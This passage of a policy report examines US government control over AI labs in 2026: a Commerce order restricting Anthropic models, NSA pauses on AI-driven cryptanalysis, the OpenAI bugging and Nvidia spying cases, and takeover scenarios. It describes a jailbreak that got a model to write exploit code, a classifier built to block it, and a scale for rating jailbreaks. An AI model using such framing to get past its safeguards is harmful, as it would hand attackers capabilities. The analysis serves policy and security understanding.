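Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy that Reuters saw, reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the law requires him to find, but not a specific incident.

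According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the incident was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They essentially asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any flaws. It identified several weaknesses and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud division took the matter to senior officials.

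Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence had nothing to gain from this jailbreak that it couldn't get from a Chinese model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also tested the workaround as the Amazon researchers had used it, and officials may have feared that a more determined user could take it further. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30. But the company had already conceded this general risk when it released the model, so the Amazon report added little to it.

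Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In an X post cited by Kahn, Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on the company or extreme hawkishness. Others blamed Anthropic's own publicity. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The Cairo Review argues similarly that a lab that withholds a model as too dangerous has accepted the main premise of state control.

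Within two weeks, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which made a vendetta against Anthropic seem less likely. Some suspicion remains because OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties.

### Was there any Chinese access?

No public evidence shows that China obtained Mythos 5 or Fable 5 before the order. The Cairo Review suggests that secret evidence of Chinese access may have contributed to the order, but gives no source.

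In spring 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the Mythos model at a closed meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Singapore. The officials refused. US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House's National Security Council reacted with alarm, according to TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model*. China would have had less reason to ask for the model if it already had it, though a government can ask openly while its spies try other routes.

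Outside data-labeling workers got into Mythos Preview that April, but they took no weights, and the model was an earlier version than the one Commerce restricted. The breach could have made officials more worried about Anthropic's control over access, but neither the company's account of the June order nor the reported contents of Lutnick's letter mentions it.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable three weeks after the government had let Fable 5 return, so the accusation doesn't show that theft prompted the earlier order. If officials had known in June that a Chinese company was copying the model on a large scale, they would have had a good reason to keep the order in place, or at least to demand more than a fix for one jailbreak.

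### The price of permission

The most concrete change was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it with government involvement to catch the technique described in the Amazon report, and says it does so in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. That finding makes the order harder to justify, because it means the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards already in place when Commerce acted.

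The June 26 letter also mentions a broader commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion, and Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate.

When access returned, Anthropic listed four commitments:

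1. Government partners get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and can test both before a broad release.
2. The company quickly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
3. It provides staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint security research.
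4. It works with the government and other labs toward a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of these arrangements are new, but Anthropic had already let the government test models before release for nearly two years. None gives officials a formal veto. But the company made them after losing its best product for more than two weeks, and it knew that Commerce could send another letter. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). "Approve" was a strong word to use, because the administration had rejected preclearance four weeks earlier.

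In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but complained that this order had followed no such process. It also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak it described would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

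### Reviews by request

Before Commerce lifted the order, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told his staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. The federal government had asked for this, and Altman thought it was the quickest way to a wide release, according to The Information. OpenAI is not known to have received an export-control letter, and may have complied without one because it had seen its main competitor lose a model overnight.

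In August the administration called in executives from the leading labs and told them the government would review new models. Officials wanted to make sure that nobody could use the models to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

VandeHei (2026) reported in December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or explain what "rejected" meant, so officials may have refused a release outright or only asked for more tests. If companies withdraw models when officials object, the government has close to a veto over releases, without a law or published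 rule that anyone could challenge in court.

### The NSA and research on breaking encryption

Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work openly in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One badly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

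The later discoveries were more serious. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private talks had been going on since the summer.

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their AI-powered cryptography research. Any further research was to stay within a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Two sources then told Reuters that both companies and Google had paused at the NSA's request. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*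 (2026), one source said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's effectively stopped in November. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every lab complied with the pause. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, so it did not withhold all its cryptographic work. The papers may have reported research finished before October.

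In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI neither announced nor denied a pause. They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and that they were adding safeguards to stop customers and their own internal models from developing new attacks.

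The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Citing it is odd if they were content with the NSA's request, but they may have accepted limits on these particular findings while opposing a general halt. The government wants everyone to adopt newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses, and the findings lose most of their value to an attacker as organizations switch. Information that an attacker intercepts and stores before the switch would remain at risk.

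The NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies that would go much further, according to Reuters. Anyone doing sensitive cryptographic work at an AI company would need a government security clearance. The agency would see any significant finding first, and the labs would limit what customers could discover. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

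A clearance rule would revive a problem from the June order, because the labs employ many foreign experts. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. The "born classified" rule of the Atomic Energy Act could produce the same result. But under that act officials could also restrict uranium, while cryptography needs only mathematics and computers. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

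Altman sided with the government. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He also called encryption a special case, so he wasn't endorsing the same authority over the rest of OpenAI's research. However, when the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s, it eventually failed.

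### Acting on the fear of a loss

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' cryptographic research and use it to make its own progress. That fear was part of the reason for a restriction, before anyone had established that a theft had occurred. This is the closest either case comes to the forecast that theft will trigger government control.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cryptography research |
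|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Weaknesses that the labs found and reported |
| Feared gain for an adversary | Use of the models by foreign military intelligence | Attacks on encryption, perhaps with stolen research |
| Form of the restriction | Binding order with penalties | Request, with stricter rules under discussion |
| Timing | Three days after release | One lab paused by October, after talks that began in the summer |
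| What the government controlled or sought to control | Who could use two models | One field of research at three labs |
| Confirmed theft by a state | None | None |
| Ownership | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The June order came within days, far faster than the laws that followed the satellite and weapons laboratory scandals, because a cabinet secretary could issue it under a power he already had, without Congress. In the autumn, the NSA made a request and the companies apparently agreed. The speed of that request is harder to judge because nobody has published the date on which the labs first reported the weaknesses, but it probably took at least weeks.

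Neither step required much proof. Commerce acted on a jailbreak that Anthropic later reproduced with weaker models, and it didn't have to persuade a judge or jury first. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed because prosecutors didn't prove his intent, but an export-control letter is based on a prediction of risk, which events can seldom disprove.

A restriction imposed quickly on thin evidence can also end quickly. Commerce withdrew its order once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak and promised closer cooperation. It could take that risk because Anthropic can again shut off access to a model on its own servers. The cryptographic findings are harder to recall once released, which may be why that pause had already lasted longer than the June order when the public heard of it.

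The labs may not stay willing to report weaknesses. They told the government about these ones themselves, whereas OpenAI did not tell the FBI about a 2023 break-in at the company. The government's response was a halt to the research, and it may soon add a rule on who can do it. Altman seems comfortable with that arrangement for encryption, but Reuters' sources describe frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers, who would have to notice the next weakness and decide whether to report it.

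## The OpenAI and Nvidia spying cases of autumn 2026

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia who had allegedly bugged an executive meeting room. On October 29, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials saw Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as the target of a Chinese spying operation. Huang resigned two weeks later.

Neither case involves a known theft of model weights. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with spying for a foreign state, and the most concrete allegation in the Nvidia case is that Chinese companies gained access to restricted chips. The government prosecuted the engineer and investigated the chip sales, but it did not take control of either company.

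### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments.

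Alfozan had no permission to use the room, but security cameras recorded him near it on several dates before staff found the device. He had also asked an office productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, according to the complaint as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). On October 5 he allegedly entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

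A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the October 5 footage shows the defendant planting a recorder. By the dates in the complaint, OpenAI had found the device five days earlier, so the footage is better evidence that he knew where it had been.

The complaint also cites questions to a chatbot about building a recorder that runs continuously, starts when someone speaks, lets the owner listen live and encrypts its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The chatbot account belonged to the engineer's wife, so prosecutors may have to show that he typed the questions.

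The device was a $14 development board, according to *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026). Labs limit outgoing data to protect their weights, but those limits would not have stopped someone from carrying a memory card out of the building in a pocket. RAND's experts worried about this kind of leak of spoken information.

The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI found the recorder and three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. OpenAI fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Google, by contrast, took 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's first uploads.

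### What prosecutors have charged

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. On November 17, after the defense asked for a speedy trial, Judge Vince Chhabria set the date for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). Prosecutors don't have to show who the recordings were for, so the charge avoids the problem that undid Ding's espionage convictions before the same judge.

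At the November hearing, Chhabria said he was worried that the defense wasn't getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors also oppose the defense's plan to review evidence with Anthropic's Claude. If the evidence includes OpenAI's secrets, the review would put them into a competitor's system. The Rosenberg case carried the same risk that prosecuting someone over secrets would expose more of them.

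OpenAI says it found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since made broader allegations, including that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. In late November they wrote that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings, along with transcripts that an AI tool had made and Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), an article by Focal News, a small local site. The article also reports that many of the recorded discussions may contain trade secrets and that at least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government.

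OpenAI's statement and the prosecutors' claims could both be true. A recorded conversation about a training method would contain no source code, yet a competitor might learn a lot from it. But "may contain" is a cautious phrase, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets.

### How far the evidence points to Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors have described several links between Alfozan and the Saudi government, mainly to argue that he would flee if released. They say he was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned Saudi AI initiative. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered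 Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

After the arrest, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would stand if bail were $10 million and said it seemed "like a blank check". On October 19, Tse ordered him held without bail, citing a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

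This is reasonable evidence that Alfozan had somewhere to go and a government willing to help him get there, but much weaker evidence of spying. Governments can recruit engineers openly, and a consulate can help a citizen in trouble without having employed him. The messages described so far don't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings or received them.

On November 24 Tse changed course and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, had written that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Tse told the court, "There is no spy story that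 we're talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to jail, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3.

Senior officials had spoken much more broadly when they announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the "super intelligence" race (the administration's preferred term for the AI race) was a national security matter. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of prosecuting people "who seek to steal our technology". As with Wen Ho Lee in 1999, the public heard about espionage, but the charges were narrower.

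Even if prosecutors prove a Saudi link, the case would differ from the forecast of a theft by a rival. Saudi Arabia is an American security partner, so the US government might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

### What officials suspected at Nvidia

The Nvidia case involves China, but most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy* (Deutscher, 2026) summarizes the Times report of October 29. US authorities believe Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed, is a Chinese asset who developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. The two are not related.

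American intelligence agencies reportedly put her under electronic surveillance, and officials briefed President Trump in 2025. The officials believed Nvidia chief Jensen Huang didn't know she had been trying to gather information for China. Trump reportedly took no action. According to a later Times report, cited in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), Trump also learned of the relationship before Huang boarded Air Force One for a trip to China in May 2026.

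It is unclear what China gained, if anything. Deutscher's summary describes an attempt to collect information but does not name any secret that officials think Alice Huang obtained. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, knows which chips are coming and who will get them, and he also lobbied Trump on trade with China. A foreign intelligence service would want to know about all of this.

Nvidia first called its chief executive's dealings with Alice Huang "not unusual or unexpected", saying that a chief executive meets thousands of customers' executives a year. About ten days later he acknowledged an affair with her, which the company's first answer had left out, and the independent members of Nvidia's board opened an investigation. Nvidia also said that regional cloud customers receive ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets. That could still be true, but outsiders can't check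 it.

The alleged method is familiar to counterintelligence agencies. According to *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026), German prosecutors accuse a married couple of posing as interpreters and car-industry employees to cultivate professors of AI and aerospace, some of whom then gave paid lectures in China to state arms companies. Such operations don't require a break-in, so RAND's stronger protections for weights would do little against them.

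### The chips that Megaspeed bought

The allegations about chips are more specific. About two years before the Times report, a Commerce Department official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found its GPUs in boxes instead of server racks. This raised suspicions that Megaspeed planned to ship the GPUs elsewhere, and the department opened an investigation.

In mid-2025, Alice Huang reportedly arranged for Megaspeed to buy about $2 billion worth of GPUs from Nvidia. The Times' sources said the chips were going to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. On November 10, The Information reported that the relationship had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies despite export controls.

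The reports seem to mix two kinds of Chinese access to chips. One is smuggling, which means moving chips into China without a license. The other is remote use, in which chips stay in Malaysia and Chinese customers use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's rule of November 19 now restricts remote use, which closes part of the gap that Megaspeed allegedly used. Officials probably began work on the rule before the first Times report, since it took effect just three weeks later.

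Nvidia says that a thorough investigation "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025. The Justice Department took over the Commerce Department's investigation in 2026, so it evidently still saw something to examine. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that Megaspeed said it takes its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously".

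These allegations matter for the forecast even though chips aren't secrets, because a hidden supply of them would make a stolen model more useful.

### Nvidia's influence on the investigation

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler in late summer 2025. Singapore had detained Alice Huang, and Teter wanted to know whether Commerce's export bureau was involved. After the call, the bureau's staff were reportedly limited in how they could investigate Megaspeed and had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter hadn't known about the affair.

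According to Yildirim, the Justice Department also eventually asked the bureau to pause its case. The request may be innocent, since prosecutors often want regulators to wait to avoid alerting suspects or disturbing evidence. The alleged limits after Teter's call are harder to explain that way, but their timing doesn't prove that the call caused them.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. He also left the board, and chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). The company named Harvey Jones, a director, as its first board chairman. Huang still owned about 3.6 percent of Nvidia. A report about his conduct at work, unrelated to China, had come out the night before, so the suspected spying may not have been the only reason he left.

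Huang had pressed Trump to relax the limits on chip sales to China, and *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia president, CEO and board member* (Harper, 2026) suggests that export policy may change without him.

### The official responses by date

| Date | Case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Nvidia | Commerce investigates Megaspeed after finding boxed chips in Malaysia |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Intelligence officials brief Trump, who reportedly takes no action |
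| Late summer 2025 | Nvidia | Commerce staff reportedly face limits on the investigation |
| 2026, before the scandal | Nvidia | Justice takes over the investigation |
| October 9 to 13, 2026 | OpenAI | The FBI arrests Alfozan; officials promise to work closely with companies |
| November 10 | Nvidia | Leading Democrats demand answers from the administration |
| November 11 | Companies generally | Nextgov reports that military investigators are helping firms guard against spies |
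| November 25 | OpenAI | Prosecutors ask a judge to return Alfozan to jail |

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Representative Ted Lieu made the demands of November 10. Schumer said Trump had been defending Huang "when he ought to be defending our national security", and asked how Nvidia's lobbying had affected decisions such as loosening export controls. Lieu said Congress would need to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, company executives, and any officials who had known what was happening. Neither proposed government control of Nvidia in these statements.

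The Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027. They will then be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican support.

### Help that companies call one-sided

Several agencies work to protect AI companies from foreign spies, but none runs the companies' security. FBI director Kash Patel said in October that protecting American AI was one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Military investigators say they are helping companies too, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The executives presumably mean that they tell the government more than it tells them.

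Nextgov also reported that in the same week, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The nomination has no known connection to either case, and CISA specializes in computer networks, so it could do little about a listening device in a conference room or a suspicious friendship.

The Nvidia affair suggests why agencies might not warn a company about a suspected spy. An agency watching a suspect learns more if she doesn't notice, and a warning to the company could reach her. American codebreakers faced a similar problem with the Soviet cables in the 1940s. If Bloomberg's account is right, Nvidia's top lawyer had to telephone an undersecretary to find out whether the government was involved in a major customer's troubles. A company can't protect itself from a threat it doesn't know about, but in this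 case the company's leader was also the suspected spy's contact, so officials had good reason to be careful about whom they told.

The government could deal with this by requiring security clearances for the leaders and senior researchers of AI companies. People with clearances must report close contacts with foreigners, while executives of private companies have no such general duty. The government would therefore learn of such relationships earlier. It would also decide who could keep those jobs, which is a step toward a takeover.

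### What the cases add to the forecast

Schumer's and Lieu's reactions partly support Aschenbrenner's prediction that Chinese infiltration would stir up Congress. But they were mostly angry about the administration's conduct and export policy. They thought the government had been too close to the company, and a takeover would bring the two closer.

The reported briefings are stronger evidence against the forecast. If the Times is right, the president learned in 2025 that a suspected Chinese agent had become close to Huang, who runs the world's most important AI chip company, and did not act. He had political reasons not to, since he and Huang were on good terms. He also had practical reasons, since officials believed Huang was unaware of the operation and a public response could have exposed their surveillance. Suspicion alone apparently wasn't enough to produce even a milder version of the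 White House's response in *AI 2027*.

The June order shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of two models because of a jailbreak. The OpenAI case, in which a foreign employee allegedly bugged executives, offers a more direct reason to restrict foreign staff. Yet Clayton, Patel and Missakian did not call for such a restriction when they announced the arrest.

One explanation is that the danger seemed over, because OpenAI had the recorder and Alfozan was in jail. In June, by contrast, officials thought an adversary might be about to gain something, and they could prevent that by cutting off access. Another explanation is that the administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months and had no similar quarrel with OpenAI. Both explanations suggest that the seriousness of alleged spying is a poor predictor of how much control the government will seek.

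It is too early to know what Congress will do about Nvidia. In the satellite affair of 1998, Congress changed the law about six months after the main press reports. The same interval in the Nvidia case would end at the end of April 2027. In both scandals, the head of the company had ties to the president or his party, and critics thought the Commerce Department had been too accommodating. A law like the one of 1998 could take chip licensing away from Commerce, but Nvidia would still run its own business.

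## Whether a confirmed theft would lead to a takeover

If investigators proved that China had copied the weights of a leading American model, the US government would almost certainly respond. Congress changed the law within months of much vaguer reports about satellites and warheads. People disagree about whether officials would take over the lab or settle for stricter security rules, sanctions and retaliation.

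The main reason for a takeover would be to protect the next model, since nothing officials do to the lab will recover the stolen one. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give the government some of the control that a takeover would, even if no model were stolen. If one passes, officials will have less need to seize a lab in an emergency, because they will already have much of the power they want.

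### Why officials might take control

Arnold argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that companies can't defend themselves against a determined foreign state. He cites weaknesses that Harris and Harris describe in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), including attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center and a way to work out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware draws. He points out that building secure data centers and supply chains takes years, while models improve in months. A lab that started this work only after a theft would remain exposed for a long time.

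The usual reply is that labs need the government's help and can accept it without giving up control. Arnold himself thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary. He would leave low-risk models alone, require safety evaluations and some secrecy for medium-risk models, and reserve military-grade protection for the most dangerous. For those, the government would audit the data centers, vet and clear the staff, and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

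But rules that strict would amount to a takeover, because officials would decide who works on the best models and what researchers may publish. So the reply holds for ordinary security advice but not for protection strict enough that it might stop a state from stealing the models.

Government vetting has limits too. A security clearance gives officials grounds to punish someone who hides a relationship with a suspected foreign agent, but they still have to find out about it.

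A theft would prove only that one company's defenses had failed once, though supporters of a takeover also argue that it would prove private custody had failed. Officials would learn little new about lab security, because the security reviews of 2026 had already found the leading labs unable to withstand a state. A theft would still change the politics, because executives could no longer call the danger hypothetical. In 1999 the suspected loss of a warhead design had the same political effect on the Energy Department, which Congress then reorganized after 20 years of poor security.

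Officials will also want voters to see them doing something, but that is no more a reason for a takeover than for other visible steps. The Nvidia affair had produced angry hearings in both chambers by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "very willful blindness", that the Senate Banking Committee expected to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17, and that subpoenas for Nvidia's board looked likely. None of these steps gives the government a say in how Nvidia is run.

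Politicians who have to act quickly tend to use plans that already exist. The Atomic Energy Act and the new nuclear weapons agency both grew out of plans drafted before the pressure peaked. The AI bills available in December 2026 mostly concern testing and releases. After a theft in early 2027, politicians would probably speed up those bills and add security requirements to them, because they would have to write a law to take over the labs almost from scratch.

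### What a takeover could not fix

Seizing the lab does nothing about the copy in the thief's data center. Supporters reply that protecting the next model matters more, and a stolen model does lose value as better ones appear. But a takeover also disrupts work on the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft leaves China two months behind the leading lab, and that new managers, clearance checks and a move to a secure site delay the lab by three months. If China kept working at its old pace, it would be a month ahead. To justify that delay, officials would have to believe that a second theft was likely and that they could prevent it.

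The government also has a long record of losing secrets of its own. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the losses have continued in this century:

- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents.
- In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen security clearance files on about 22 million people from its personnel office.
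- In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that came from the NSA. The next year, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

The Energy Department, which would receive the labs' weights under one bill, suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). In 2020 Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks and those of its nuclear weapons agency. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes roughly 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The foundation concludes that giving the government copies of the weights would only create more places to steal them from.

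The NSA's losses are more relevant than the thefts from the personnel files and the Energy Department's business networks. Those were on office systems, which are much easier to break into than an isolated network for top secret material, whereas the NSA specializes in protecting secrets and would probably help guard the weights. Snowden already had permission to be on the agency's systems, as Linwei Ding did at Google, and a change of ownership doesn't remove that kind of risk. These failures show that officials couldn't promise safety in return for control. They can't show whether the NSA would do better than a private lab, because the public hears about the government's failures but seldom about the attacks it stops.

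Attribution is another obstacle. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. American codebreakers needed years to identify the spies from Soviet cables, and investigators never publicly proved who leaked the W88 warhead design. Even when officials know who is responsible, they may keep quiet to protect an informant or a wiretap, and a president would have difficulty justifying a takeover without showing the evidence.

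However, slow attribution would delay sanctions and sabotage against the thief more than it would delay new rules for the lab. The government needs attribution mainly to punish the thief, but it can impose rules on the lab simply because it believes the lab is insecure. Congress reorganized the weapons laboratories in 1999 while the FBI was still looking for the source of the leak, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without accusing anyone of obtaining them.

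A takeover could also drive away foreign-born researchers. Lohn told the congressional commission on China that Beijing's efforts to recruit AI experts had benefited from American policies that repelled foreign talent, and he recommended more welcoming visa policies. Clearance rules would have the opposite effect, since foreign citizens generally can't get an American security clearance. The June order already denied Anthropic's foreign staff access to two of the company's own models.

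Supporters could answer that only a few dozen people need to know the most sensitive methods, so a lab could keep most of its foreign employees on other work. But some of those few dozen may be foreign, and if they leave for a lab abroad, they will take their knowledge of the methods with them, so a measure meant to stop leaks will have caused one. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a Chinese lab that lost its best researchers after nationalization could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computing power, so Beijing has reason to steer its labs without seizing them.

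Finally, the government has little reason to take over a lab that cooperates. In 2026 the leading labs let officials test models before release, reported weaknesses in encryption to the NSA, and apparently paused some research when the agency asked. If a lab whose weights had been stolen cooperated as readily on security, officials could get most of what they wanted in a few meetings.

Such cooperation depends on the companies' consent, though, and they have refused the government before. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the Pentagon pressed it to drop them. After a theft, labs and the government would be most likely to disagree over measures that would weaken a lab against its competitors, such as disconnecting its data centers or removing many employees at once. A lab might agree to these only if its rivals had to do the same, which would require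 a rule for the whole industry.

### Ownership as a last resort

In 2024 some AI policy researchers argued that the most likely form of US government control over AI was soft nationalization, not the new Manhattan Project that others had forecast. They expected the government to increase its control as its national security concerns grew, and to take ownership only if everything else failed.

They gave several reasons. American policymakers generally believe private competition produces better technology, and would fear losing the lead over China if they ended it. The industry was far larger than anything the government had nationalized, with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people. Several leading labs belonged to huge companies such as Google and Meta, whose other products depended on the same models, so separating a lab from its parent would be hard and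 expensive. Above all, they thought the government could meet its security needs with weaker measures.

They listed 13 groups of such measures, each ranging from mild to severe. For oversight, the government might first ask for data on a lab's operations and eventually station permanent officials there. For management, it might begin with advisers and later appoint directors or approve executives, as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It might ask labs to report large training runs, then require permission for them, then ban the largest. Officials could combine measures from different groups to suit a particular threat.

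The argument implies that officials would respond to a theft by addressing the weakness the thief had used. They would demand security clearances if an insider copied the weights, or limits on outgoing data if the weights left over the network. In either case they would have no reason to buy the company, because its shareholders had nothing to do with the theft.

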